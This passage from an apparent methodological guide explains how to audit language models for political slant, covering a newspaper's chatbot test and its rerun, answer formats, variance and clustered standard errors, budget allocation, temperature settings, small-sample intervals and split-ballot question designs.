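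Grok and Gemini therefore have the same net slant, 7 points to the left (40 − 33 and 7 − 0), but Grok took a side in about 73% of its answers and Gemini in about 7%. An audit that published only the net figure would hide this difference.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which is generally with more room for context. A critic then reran the experiment on two of the models, removing its restrictions in stages. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

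| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | similar | 38% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34% | 9.3% |
| Without any system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic coded the answers with a judge model that matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, so the change of coder probably doesn't explain the drop.

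The first four rows of the table use the same questions and differ only in their instructions, so the answer format caused GPT-5.5's fall from 80% to 34%. The change in the last row comes from question selection. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed, for instance, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, which most Republicans would also oppose.

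The split between format (46 points) and question selection (18 points) depends on the order of the steps. The critic dropped the fringe questions only after removing the system prompt, and dropping them from the Post's own results might have made a larger or smaller difference.

The final row uses 95 answers per model, apparently five to each of 19 questions, so the critic must have dropped 11 of the original 30. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 24 of the 30, or 80%. Even if all 11 dropped questions were among those 24, it would still have given left-only answers to 13 of the remaining 19, or 68%. The fringe questions can therefore have added at most 12 points to the Post's headline figure. On the mainstream questions, changing the format reduced GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers from at least 68% to about 16%.

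The same calculation is less useful for Claude, which gave left-only answers to 13 of the Post's questions. Anywhere from 2 to 13 of those could be among the 19 that remained. Anyone with the raw data could settle the matter by scoring the 19 questions separately under each set of instructions, without collecting new answers.

The critic also removed the instructions one at a time to see which mattered. The ban on a title seemed to have more effect than the reading level, possibly because the word "essay" leads the model to argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

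Still, the word limit can't fully explain one-sided answers, because Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time under the same 30-word limit. A tight limit makes a model leave something out, and an auditor can learn from what it omits. GPT-5.5 usually dropped the right's arguments and hardly ever the left's. But a short answer doesn't show whether the missing arguments would have appeared in a longer one, and for GPT-5.5 they often did.

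### Both sides, but still a preference

The critic did not conclude that the models were neutral. Two newer models rescored the answers to the mainstream questions under a stricter rule, which also counted an answer as leaning left if it gave both sides but preferred the left's arguments or barely considered the right's. Under that rule, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some leftward preference. When the auditor looked only for missing arguments, 15.8% of the same GPT-5.5 answers counted as slanted.

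Most of the preferences were mild. On a third measure, each answer's overall political position, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% were even-handed, 15.8% were centre-left and none were further left.

Readers of the replication raised a more basic objection, that counting sides can miss bias. One described a model that always mentions arguments from both sides but always picks the left-wing policy when asked to choose between two. It would pass the Post's test perfectly, but few people would call it neutral. Counting arguments would also miss bias in reasoning, which another reader suspected matters most. A model with this bias follows evidence more readily towards conclusions that liberals like than towards ones that conservatives like, or the reverse.

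Counting sides also rewards false balance, as with Musk's memes and Hitler. When the Post asked about conquering territory for resources, Gemini offered both sides, while no other model made a case for conquest.

Because of the first objection, forced choice is still useful as a follow-up. An auditor can ask the open question in one conversation and require a choice in a new one. Balanced free answers and evenly split choices together are much stronger evidence of neutrality than either result alone. If the free answers are balanced but every choice goes to the left, the model has a preference that usually doesn't show in its writing. Whether that counts as slant depends on the target quantity, because the preference matters little to someone who asks for an explanation of a policy but a great deal to someone who asks which policy to support.

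### Questionnaire scores and other tasks

Forced choice would be even more useful if a questionnaire score predicted how a model behaves in other work. To test whether it does, Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each, and then had them rate the slant of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The reference ratings came from Ground News, which combines the ratings of several media monitors.

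As a group, the models recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones and tended to rate centrist articles as slightly left-leaning. But the questionnaire scores did not significantly predict which models made more of these errors. The economic score had almost no relation to errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855, where the usual threshold is below 0.05). Cultural progressivism came closer to predicting the gap between errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.066). Surprisingly, the more progressive models had, if anything, a smaller gap.

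This is weak evidence that no link exists, because a moderate one could easily have escaped notice. With only 26 models, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance about one time in three. Nearly all the models also fell into the same quarter of the Political Compass, and if their questionnaire scores barely differ, those scores can't explain much of how the models differ elsewhere. The reference ratings add noise too, since they describe whole news outlets and not individual articles. Until someone finds a link, an auditor who wants to know how a model labels news has to test it on that task.

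### Choosing a format

The definition of the target quantity should specify the answer format, along with the questions and the weights. To support a claim about what people see when they ask a chatbot about politics, the auditor should ask open questions, set no limit on length, and keep the product's own system prompt in place. The sample definition above would then cover "answers to open questions, with no limit on length". If the product keeps answers short, as a voice assistant might, the auditor should use the product's limit.

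To support a claim about writing help, an audit should use writing tasks, ideally taken from real requests, as in IssueBench. The neutral version of a task should name a topic ("the adoption of the euro") rather than assert a proposal ("why Sweden should adopt the euro"). If an audit can only use proposals, it should pair each one with its reverse, as Faulborn and colleagues did.

Forced choice suits audits of software that requires the model to choose, and the auditor should then copy the software's instructions word for word. It also works as a quick first screening of many models, as long as the auditor reports how often each model declined to choose when allowed to. For the model at the start of this section, that means reporting both the 90% of answers that were balanced and the 40-point slant.

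Röttger and colleagues (2024) recommended making "local" claims, limited to the setting of the test, rather than "global" claims about a model's values. The Post found that GPT-5.5, when told to answer in 30 words, gave only left-leaning arguments, some of them fringe, on 24 of 30 questions. That finding is well supported as a local claim, but the evidence does not support the same figure for ChatGPT's political answers in general.

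## How many questions are needed, and how many answers to each?

An auditor with a fixed budget can ask a model more questions or collect more answers to each one. More answers give a more precise measure of how the model handles the questions on the list. But most audits make claims about politics in general, so they usually benefit more from extra questions, which show whether the model handles other political matters the same way. A short formula shows how much more useful the extra questions are.

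### The variance of an average score

For the sample target quantity from earlier, an answer scores +1 if it takes the Republican position, −1 if it takes the Democratic one and 0 if it takes neither, and the auditor's estimate is the average score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set and splits each score into parts. Adapted to an audit, answer *k* to question *i* scores

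s(i, k) = μ + b(i) + e(i, k)

where μ is the slant over the whole population of questions, b(i) is how far the model's true average on question *i* lies from μ, and e(i, k) is the chance deviation of a single answer. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of b is the between-question variance. The average variance of e is the within-question variance.

Now average the K answers to one question. They all share the same b(i), so averaging doesn't shrink it, but it does divide the variance of the chance part by K. Averaging over n independently drawn questions then divides everything by n:

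variance of the average score = (between + within / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. More answers reduce only one of the two terms, while more questions reduce both.

Suppose the between-question variance is 0.08 and the within-question variance is 0.12. The total, 0.20, would fit a model that takes a side in about a fifth of its answers.

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
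|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 0.042 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.038 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 0.029 |

With 60 questions, going from 5 answers each to 20 adds 900 calls to the model and lowers the standard error by only 0.004. Asking 240 questions once each gives a smaller standard error than asking 60 questions 20 times each, with a fifth of the calls. Even with unlimited answers to each of the 60 questions, the standard error would be √(0.08 / 60), or 0.037.

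Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit on programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 99 problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so repeats had little randomness to average away. For the median model, unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 37% in the example above. The figure for political answers could be higher or lower, and the study's low temperature (0.3 for most models) probably made repeats less useful than they would be at ordinary settings.

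### Why 600 answers can be worth 130

Suppose the auditor collects ten answers to each of the 60 questions. If all 600 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.20 / 600) = 0.018. The formula gives √((0.08 + 0.012) / 60) = 0.039, more than twice as much.

The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the answers to one question are. It is the between-question share of the total variance:

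ρ = between / (between + within) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4

The *design effect*, a standard quantity in survey sampling, is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

1 + (K − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6

The 600 answers carry only as much information as about 130 independent ones (600 / 4.6). Collecting more answers to the same 60 questions cannot raise that number above 150 (60 / 0.4).

A *clustered standard error* uses the data themselves to correct for this. For every pair of answers in the same cluster, Miller's version multiplies one answer's difference from the overall average by the other's. It divides the sum of these products by the square of the total number of answers, adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error, and takes the square root. If answers in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error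 grows. When every question has the same number of answers, you can get almost the same result by averaging the answers to each question and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of questions.

Questions can also form clusters, since a model that leans left on one question about immigration may well lean left on the next. Miller reports that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew repeated sets of 100 maths problems. Scores typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one set to the next when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 were variants of only ten templates.

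The company audits described earlier have this structure. OpenAI's 500 prompts cover 100 topics, and Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover 150. If two pairs on the same topic had a correlation of only 0.2, nine pairs per topic would give a design effect of 2.6, and the 1,350 pairs would give about as much precision as 520 independent ones. An auditor who draws topics at random and then writes several questions on each should cluster by topic, which also accounts for the correlation between repeated answers to the same question.

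Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters, because a handful of topics is too few to estimate how much topics differ. Qiu tested a cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times from random redraws of whole clusters. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time with programming tasks from just two code repositories. Qiu also estimated ρ from separate data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the same kinds of concentrated test, these intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Covering more topics is simpler for an auditor who is still writing the questions.

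### Dividing the budget

If good political questions took no work to produce, the auditor should ask each one once and keep adding new ones. But someone has to write each question, check that it belongs to the population, and have reviewers from both sides read it. Getting an answer requires only paying the model fee and coding the response.

With n questions and K answers to each, the total cost is n × (cost per question + K × cost per answer). For a fixed budget, the variance is therefore proportional to

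(between + within / K) × (cost per question + K × cost per answer)

When this is multiplied out, one term grows with K (between × cost per answer × K) and another shrinks (within × cost per question / K). Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the rule

K = √( (cost per question / cost per answer) × (within / between) )

If a question costs as much as 25 answers, K = √(25 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 6.1, or about 6. The next table shows what an auditor could do with a budget equal to the cost of 3,000 answers.

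| Answers to each question | Questions affordable | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 107 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 96 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 81 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 66 | 0.036 |

Anything from 3 to 12 answers is nearly as good as 6, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough.

The auditor also needs the two variances, and can estimate them from a small pilot of 40 questions, each asked three times. To estimate the within-question variance, the auditor calculates the sample variance of each question's three scores (the squared distances from their mean, added up and divided by 2) and averages the results over the 40 questions. To estimate the between-question variance, the auditor calculates the variance of the 40 question averages and subtracts a third of the within-question variance, because some of the spread between averages is only chance. If the within-question variance and the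 variance of the averages are both 0.12, the estimated between-question variance is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a usable pilot, which estimated the intraclass correlation with a typical error of about 0.1. They regard estimating this correlation as the main reason to repeat questions on their benchmark. An auditor who asks every question once can still calculate a valid standard error for the average, but can't tell whether the model has firm stances that differ between questions or gives erratic answers to all of them.

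Repeats can also vary the form of a question, which makes them more useful to the auditor. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking every question three times in the same form produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using a pilot to choose between new questions, new wordings and repeats.

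Wording matters even more when all the questions share one set of instructions. If those instructions shift every answer to the left, adding questions does not average out the shift. Suppose the effect of instructions has a standard deviation of 3 points across acceptable versions. An audit of 240 questions with a single version then has a standard error of √(0.029² + 0.03²) = 0.042, rather than 0.029. Spreading four versions evenly over the questions reduces it to about 0.033. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, similarly notes that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

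*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the data to decide how to divide a budget of model outputs between new tasks and repeats of selected tasks. It then uses the disagreement between repeats to set an upper limit on the error. If the repeats mostly agree, the interval can be narrower at the same confidence level. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. It might also narrow the intervals in an audit of a model with steady political stances, though the programming results don't establish that.

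### When the claim concerns only a fixed list

The between-question variance is in the formula because another auditor, drawing other questions, would get another average. If the claim covers only the questions on the list, no other draw is possible and that term drops out:

variance of the average score = within / (n × K)

For 60 questions with five answers each, the standard error falls from 0.042 to 0.020. With 20 answers each, it is 0.010, so repeated answers are a good use of money for this kind of claim.

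Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the listed questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the broader universe of similar questions, and explain that each needs its own interval. Treating all the answers as independent gives the wrong interval for both. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, it made the typical interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed list.

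Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language (*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*). On the economic axis, Mistral Large scored 1.31 points further left in French than in English. The standard deviation of this difference across the four runs was 0.315. If the runs are treated as independent measurements, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 1.8 points further left, so on this questionnaire the shift is unlikely to be chance.

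The team also redrew the questions at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. The 95% range of the results ran from −3.19 to +0.94. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use this range to show how much a result depends on particular items. They don't treat it as ordinary sampling error, because nobody drew the test's propositions at random from a larger set. The French shift for Mistral Large depends heavily on the items chosen, so an auditor shouldn't assume that another economic questionnaire would reproduce it.

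Many audits fall between the two cases. The sample target quantity covers 200 policy topics, and an auditor might ask about 60 of them. If each topic has just one question, the between-question variance shrinks by the share of topics already covered:

variance of the average score = ((1 − 60/200) × between + within / K) / 60

With five answers each, the standard error is 0.037, compared with 0.042 for an unlimited population. If the auditor covers all 200 topics, the between-question term disappears and the standard error falls to 0.011. When Qiu left out this *finite-population correction*, predictions of how much concentrating the questions would increase the spread of scores were off by 13% to 35%.

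On a fixed list, the auditor can also collect more answers to the questions where the model's answers vary more. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, which sets the number of answers to each question in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose 20 of the 60 questions have a within-question variance of 0.30 and the other 40 have 0.03. Collecting ten answers to each question gives a standard error of 0.014. Dividing the same 600 answers into 18 for each high-variance question and 6 for each low-variance question reduces it to 0.012. The standard deviations have to be estimated from a first round of answers, and a question that appears to have low variance after three answers may not, so every question should still get several.

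Which standard error to report depends on the wording of the conclusion. The smaller one is enough for a conclusion such as "The model leaned left on these 60 questions". A claim that a model systematically favours a party, as in the Energy Department's contract clause, also covers questions the auditor never asked, so it needs the larger one.

### The smallest slant an audit can detect

Before collecting answers, the auditor should check that the design could detect a slant large enough to matter. The usual test reports a slant if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true slant were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below that line half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), the true slant must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero:

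smallest detectable slant = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

In the first table's designs, 60 questions asked once can reliably detect a slant of 16 points, five answers each bring that down to 12, and 20 answers each bring it to 11. The 240 questions asked once can detect 8 points. To find the number of questions for a chosen slant, turn the formula around:

n = 2.8² × (between + within / K) / slant²

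Detecting a 5-point slant takes 628 questions with one answer each, or 314 with six answers each. With only 60 questions, the smallest detectable slant is about 10 points, however many answers are collected for each question.

An audit that is too small can also exaggerate slant. With 60 questions asked once each, an estimate must exceed 11.3 points to be statistically significant. If the true slant is 5 points, only about one such audit in seven will produce a significant result, and any significant result in the correct direction will be more than double the true slant. If small audits are selected for publication because their findings are significant, the published results could therefore make models look far more slanted than they are.

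The number of questions needed also depends on the model, as The Washington Post's 30-question test shows. Grok and Gemini both had a net slant of 7 points to the left. If the questions are treated as a sample from a wider set, the 95% margin is about 31 points either way for Grok, which often took one side or the other, and about 9 points for Gemini, which rarely did, so neither slant is distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5's net slant under the same instructions was 77 points, and 30 questions are plenty to show that a slant of that size is not due to chance.

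These figures all apply to one model's average. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variance between questions cancels out, so repeating each question becomes more valuable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in such comparisons, the noise from varying answers to the same question typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions.

### Why temperature zero is no cure

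Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to save the cost of averaging out randomness in the answers. Doing so may simply turn that randomness into variance between questions, which repeating each question can't reduce.

In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of answering "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0, so the within-question variance disappears but the between-question variance triples to 1/4. With 60 questions and five answers to each, the standard error is 0.044 at a temperature of 1 and 0.065 at 0.

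The setting can also change the slant. Suppose a model at its normal setting picks the left-wing option 60 times in 100 on every forced choice, a slant of 20 points. At 0 it picks that option every time, a slant of 100 points. The higher figure might be correct for software that runs the model at 0, but it would be far too high for a chatbot that runs it at the normal setting.

Repeating a question at temperature 0 mostly produces copies of the same answer. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 0.5, noting that counting near-identical answers as independent would overstate the sample size.

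The copies do not always match, either. The changes in batch size described earlier affect the answer because they may change the order in which software adds numbers. The order matters because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, whereas adding 0.1 after the subtraction leaves 0.1. In the lab's test of 1,000 identical requests, the first difference appeared at around the 103rd token, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). A one-word answer would have ended long before that, but an essay is long enough for small differences to appear.

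*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different processors, which can also shift the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical variation had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The answers to a forced-choice question fall in that middle range when the model gives them nearly equal probabilities.

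An auditor can learn little from this leftover variation about how the model behaves at its normal setting. Wording also still affects the outputs at temperature 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, altering the input at that temperature more than doubled the share of distinct outputs from both models, to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and 27% for llama3.1-8b.

Some models that don't let users set the temperature ignore a request for 0 without returning an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for example, that model ignores any temperature value in the request. An auditor who didn't check could report a temperature of 0 for answers that the model produced at its default.

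When the answer is a single token, as in some forced-choice tests, Miller suggests recording the token probabilities, if the provider reveals them, rather than repeating the question. This removes the within-question variance, and a model with a 0.60 probability of "agree" scores 0.60. The method doesn't work for free text or for models that reason before they answer, which still need several answers at the product's normal temperature.

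### Intervals for small audits

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. With few questions, this approximation can fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

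The failure is most obvious near 0% and 100%. If a model gives a left-wing answer to none of 20 questions, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 20) = 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying certainty that the model never gives one. If it gives a left-wing answer to 18 of the 20, the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%.

For a simple proportion, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

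( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16% for 0 left-wing answers out of 20, and from 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. A Bayesian interval starts by treating every true rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S left-wing answers to N questions, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the 95% interval runs between its 2.5% and 97.5% points. For 0 out of 20, its upper limit is also 16%.

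Both methods assume independent answers, so an auditor can't apply them to 600 answers from 60 questions. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model with clusters built in worked across the sample sizes. In an audit, such a model would give each question its own rate of left-wing answers, treat those rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution's average and spread. The team has released free software for the calculation.

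A score that runs from −1 to +1 isn't a proportion, so the Wilson formula doesn't fit it. A simple improvement is to calculate the interval from the question averages and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.26 for 10 questions, 2.09 for 20 and 2.00 for 60. This accounts for uncertainty in the standard error. It doesn't solve the problem that when a model stays neutral on nearly every question, one or two answers determine the whole estimate. If all the scores are 0, the t interval still shrinks to a point.

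Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies commonly publish charts with error bars that extend one standard error on each side, often without a clear label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. For the 60 questions asked once, the bar would extend 6 points either way, while the 95% interval extends 11.

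## How does a split-ballot design work when the respondent is a model?

The standard errors above measure how much a result could vary by chance, but not how much it depends on the auditor's wording. Pollsters measure the effect of wording with split-ballot experiments, which give different forms of a question to randomly chosen parts of a sample. The same design works for an audit, and it's more precise with language models than with people.

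### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known split-ballot experiment in 1941. Interviewers asked half of a sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard "forbid" instead of "allow". According to Frankovic's CBS News column *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them.

Because chance decided who heard which form, the two halves should have held about the same mix of opinions. A gap between their answers must come from the form or from the luck of the draw. The standard error of the difference shows how much luck to expect:

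SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

With 1,000 people in each half, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, so a 21-point gap would be ten times what chance typically produces. The argument fails if the halves differ in some other way that could affect the answers. Krosnick (*Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, 2010) calls such a difference a confound. Random assignment protects against the most common confound, which arises when people choose their own group.

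The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their book, nearly 80% of their respondents opposed forbidding the speeches, but only about 55% favoured allowing them. The archive of their work, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 1984), holds data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys.

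Changing a question's wording often makes little difference. Schuman and Presser's respondents treated "abortion" and "ending a pregnancy" as equivalent. In a 1989 survey, 34% of Americans would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. But in the same survey, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% did not want the law to allow them. It is hard to predict which pairs of words will produce such a gap, so an auditor has to test them.

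A gap between the answers to two question forms doesn't show which form is right. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions to indifferent people, who say no to both. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes that people translate similar attitudes into different answers, and that the two forms are equally valid. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that split-ballot experiments test whether forms give consistent answers, but usually can't identify the best form. An auditor who finds a gap between two reasonable forms should therefore average over both and publish the gap, rather than keep whichever form seems more natural.

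### Asking every question in every form

Krosnick strongly prefers to give each person only one form of a question, because answering one form can distort the answer to the other. People may lose patience with a question that sounds like a repeat, or remember their earlier answer and try to be consistent with it. They may also look for a difference in meaning, because in ordinary conversation nobody asks the same thing twice. For example, someone who has just rated their satisfaction with life might take a question about happiness to be about their mood. One study found that a 20-minute gap was long enough to prevent such effects, but Krosnick doubts that this holds for every question.

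None of this applies to a model in a fresh conversation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, asked the models every question in its datasets in five phrasings. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) gave models including GPT-3.5 both the forbid and the allow versions of survey questions.

This pairing makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a model leans left on immigration and right on taxes. If most of the immigration questions happen to land in form A and most of the tax questions in form B, form A will look as if it pushes answers to the left. When every question appears in both forms, the auditor compares each question only with itself. In the notation used earlier, the model's average score on question *i* is μ + b(i) in form B and μ + b(i) + a(i) in form A, where a(i) is the effect of the form on that question. Subtracting one from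 the other leaves a(i). The question's own lean, b(i), cancels out however large it is, and the between-question variance disappears from the formula:

variance of the average difference = (variance of a + 2 × within / K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K the number of answers to each question in each form.

An auditor has 60 questions and collects 600 answers, with the variances used earlier, 0.08 between questions and 0.12 within them. If each form contains 30 randomly chosen questions, each asked ten times, the standard error of the difference between forms is √(2 × (0.08 + 0.012) / 30) = 0.078. If every question appears in both forms, five times in each, and the effect of the form has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the standard error is √((0.01 + 0.048) / 60) = 0.031. The smallest effect the audit can reliably detect falls from 22 points to 9 with the same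 number of answers. To calculate the standard error for the second design from real data, the auditor subtracts one form's average from the other's for each question, then divides the standard deviation of the 60 differences by √60.

If a loaded wording moves half the questions 10 points to the left and the other half 10 points to the right, its average effect is zero. Krosnick points out that when each person gets only one form, opposite shifts like these cancel and the experiment understates how many answers would have changed. An auditor with paired data can see the shifts in the list of differences, after allowing for chance, and should report the spread of the differences as well as their average.

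The paired comparison is valid only if the form is the only difference between the two sets of conversations. The auditor therefore has to switch off any memory feature and use each form in a separate conversation.

Timing can also bias the comparison between forms. If the auditor collects all the answers to form A on Monday and all the answers to form B on Friday, and the company updates the model on Wednesday, any change caused by the update will look like an effect of the form. To prevent this, the auditor can work in rounds, sending every question in every form once, in random order, before starting the next round. An update then affects both forms about equally, and the auditor can look for it by comparing the rounds.

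### Crossing wording, direction and option order

Two forms of a question can differ in several features, which statisticians call factors. A *crossed* design combines every version of each factor with every version of the others. For example, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes an experiment on barbecues in public parks in which 151 people received either a forbid or an allow question and read either strong or weak arguments, making 2 × 2 = 4 groups.

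An audit might cross three factors, for 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms. For a question on the minimum wage, they could be:

- wording: "raise the minimum wage" or "make employers pay a higher minimum wage"
- direction: the statement supports the increase or opposes it
- option order: "agree" comes first or "disagree" does

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) varies the options in a similar way. In its question on affirmative action, one version labels "Favor" as option A and "Oppose" as option B, and the other swaps the letters. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* keeps the option order the same across phrasings. This takes fewer prompts, but the result applies only to that order.

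Here are invented results for a minimum wage increase, with 100 answers to each form. Each percentage is the share of answers that favour the increase, whether the model agreed with a statement for it or disagreed with a statement against it.

| Statement | First option | "Raise" | "Make employers pay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the increase | Agree | 72% | 68% |
| Supports the increase | Disagree | 64% | 60% |
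| Opposes the increase | Agree | 52% | 48% |
| Opposes the increase | Disagree | 60% | 56% |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average across the four forms that use one version of it minus the average across the four that use the other. For wording it is 62 − 58 = 4 points. For direction it is 66 − 54 = 12 points, which indicates a tendency to agree, since the model favours the increase more often when the answer that supports it is "agree".

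Each main effect uses all 800 answers, 400 on each side, and has a standard error of √(2 × 0.24 / 400) ≈ 0.035. Three separate experiments with the same precision would need 2,400 answers. With 800 answers, the effect of direction is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the effect of wording might be due to chance.

Putting "agree" first raises support by 8 points when the statement supports the increase (70 versus 62) and lowers it by 8 points when the statement opposes the increase (50 versus 58). In both cases, the model says "agree" more often when that option comes first. The two effects on support cancel out, so option order has a main effect of zero (60 − 60). When the effect of one factor depends on another, the factors have an *interaction*. The auditor measures it by subtracting one effect from the other, which gives 8 − (−8) = 16 points.

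This interaction is 2.3 standard errors from zero. Its standard error is 0.069, twice that of a main effect, because it compares four groups of 200 answers rather than two groups of 400. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many answers as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the auditor only wants the model's stance, they can use the average over all eight forms, which is 60%. Averaging cancels out both the habit of agreeing and the preference for the first option.

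Interactions also determine whether an auditor can safely compare two models on a single form, just as they do when pollsters compare two years. The gap between forbidding and not allowing was 21 points in Rugg's data and about 25 in the 1970s, so form and year barely interacted. Either form would have shown tolerance of the speeches rising by 30 points or slightly more. Comparing the 25% who would allow the speeches in the older survey with the nearly 80% who were against forbidding them in the 1970s would have given a false rise of about 55 points. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, likewise found that the effects of two other changes of form did not interact with time between 1974 and 1982.

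But Kalton and Schuman warn that differences between groups do not always hold when the form of a question changes. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% disagreed when the statement said social conditions were more to blame. Reversing the statement also changed how answers varied with education. An auditor comparing two models should therefore give every form to both and check whether the gap between them depends on the form.

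### How many answers a form effect takes

The usual standard of 80% power gives the number of answers needed for a single question. When the stance is near 50%, each form needs

n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.25 / effect²

answers. For a 10-point effect that is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392, so about 390 answers per form and 780 in total. A 5-point effect takes about 1,570 per form. In the 2 × 2 × 2 design, 98 answers to each of the eight forms put 392 on each side of every main effect, so the same 784 answers can test all three factors.

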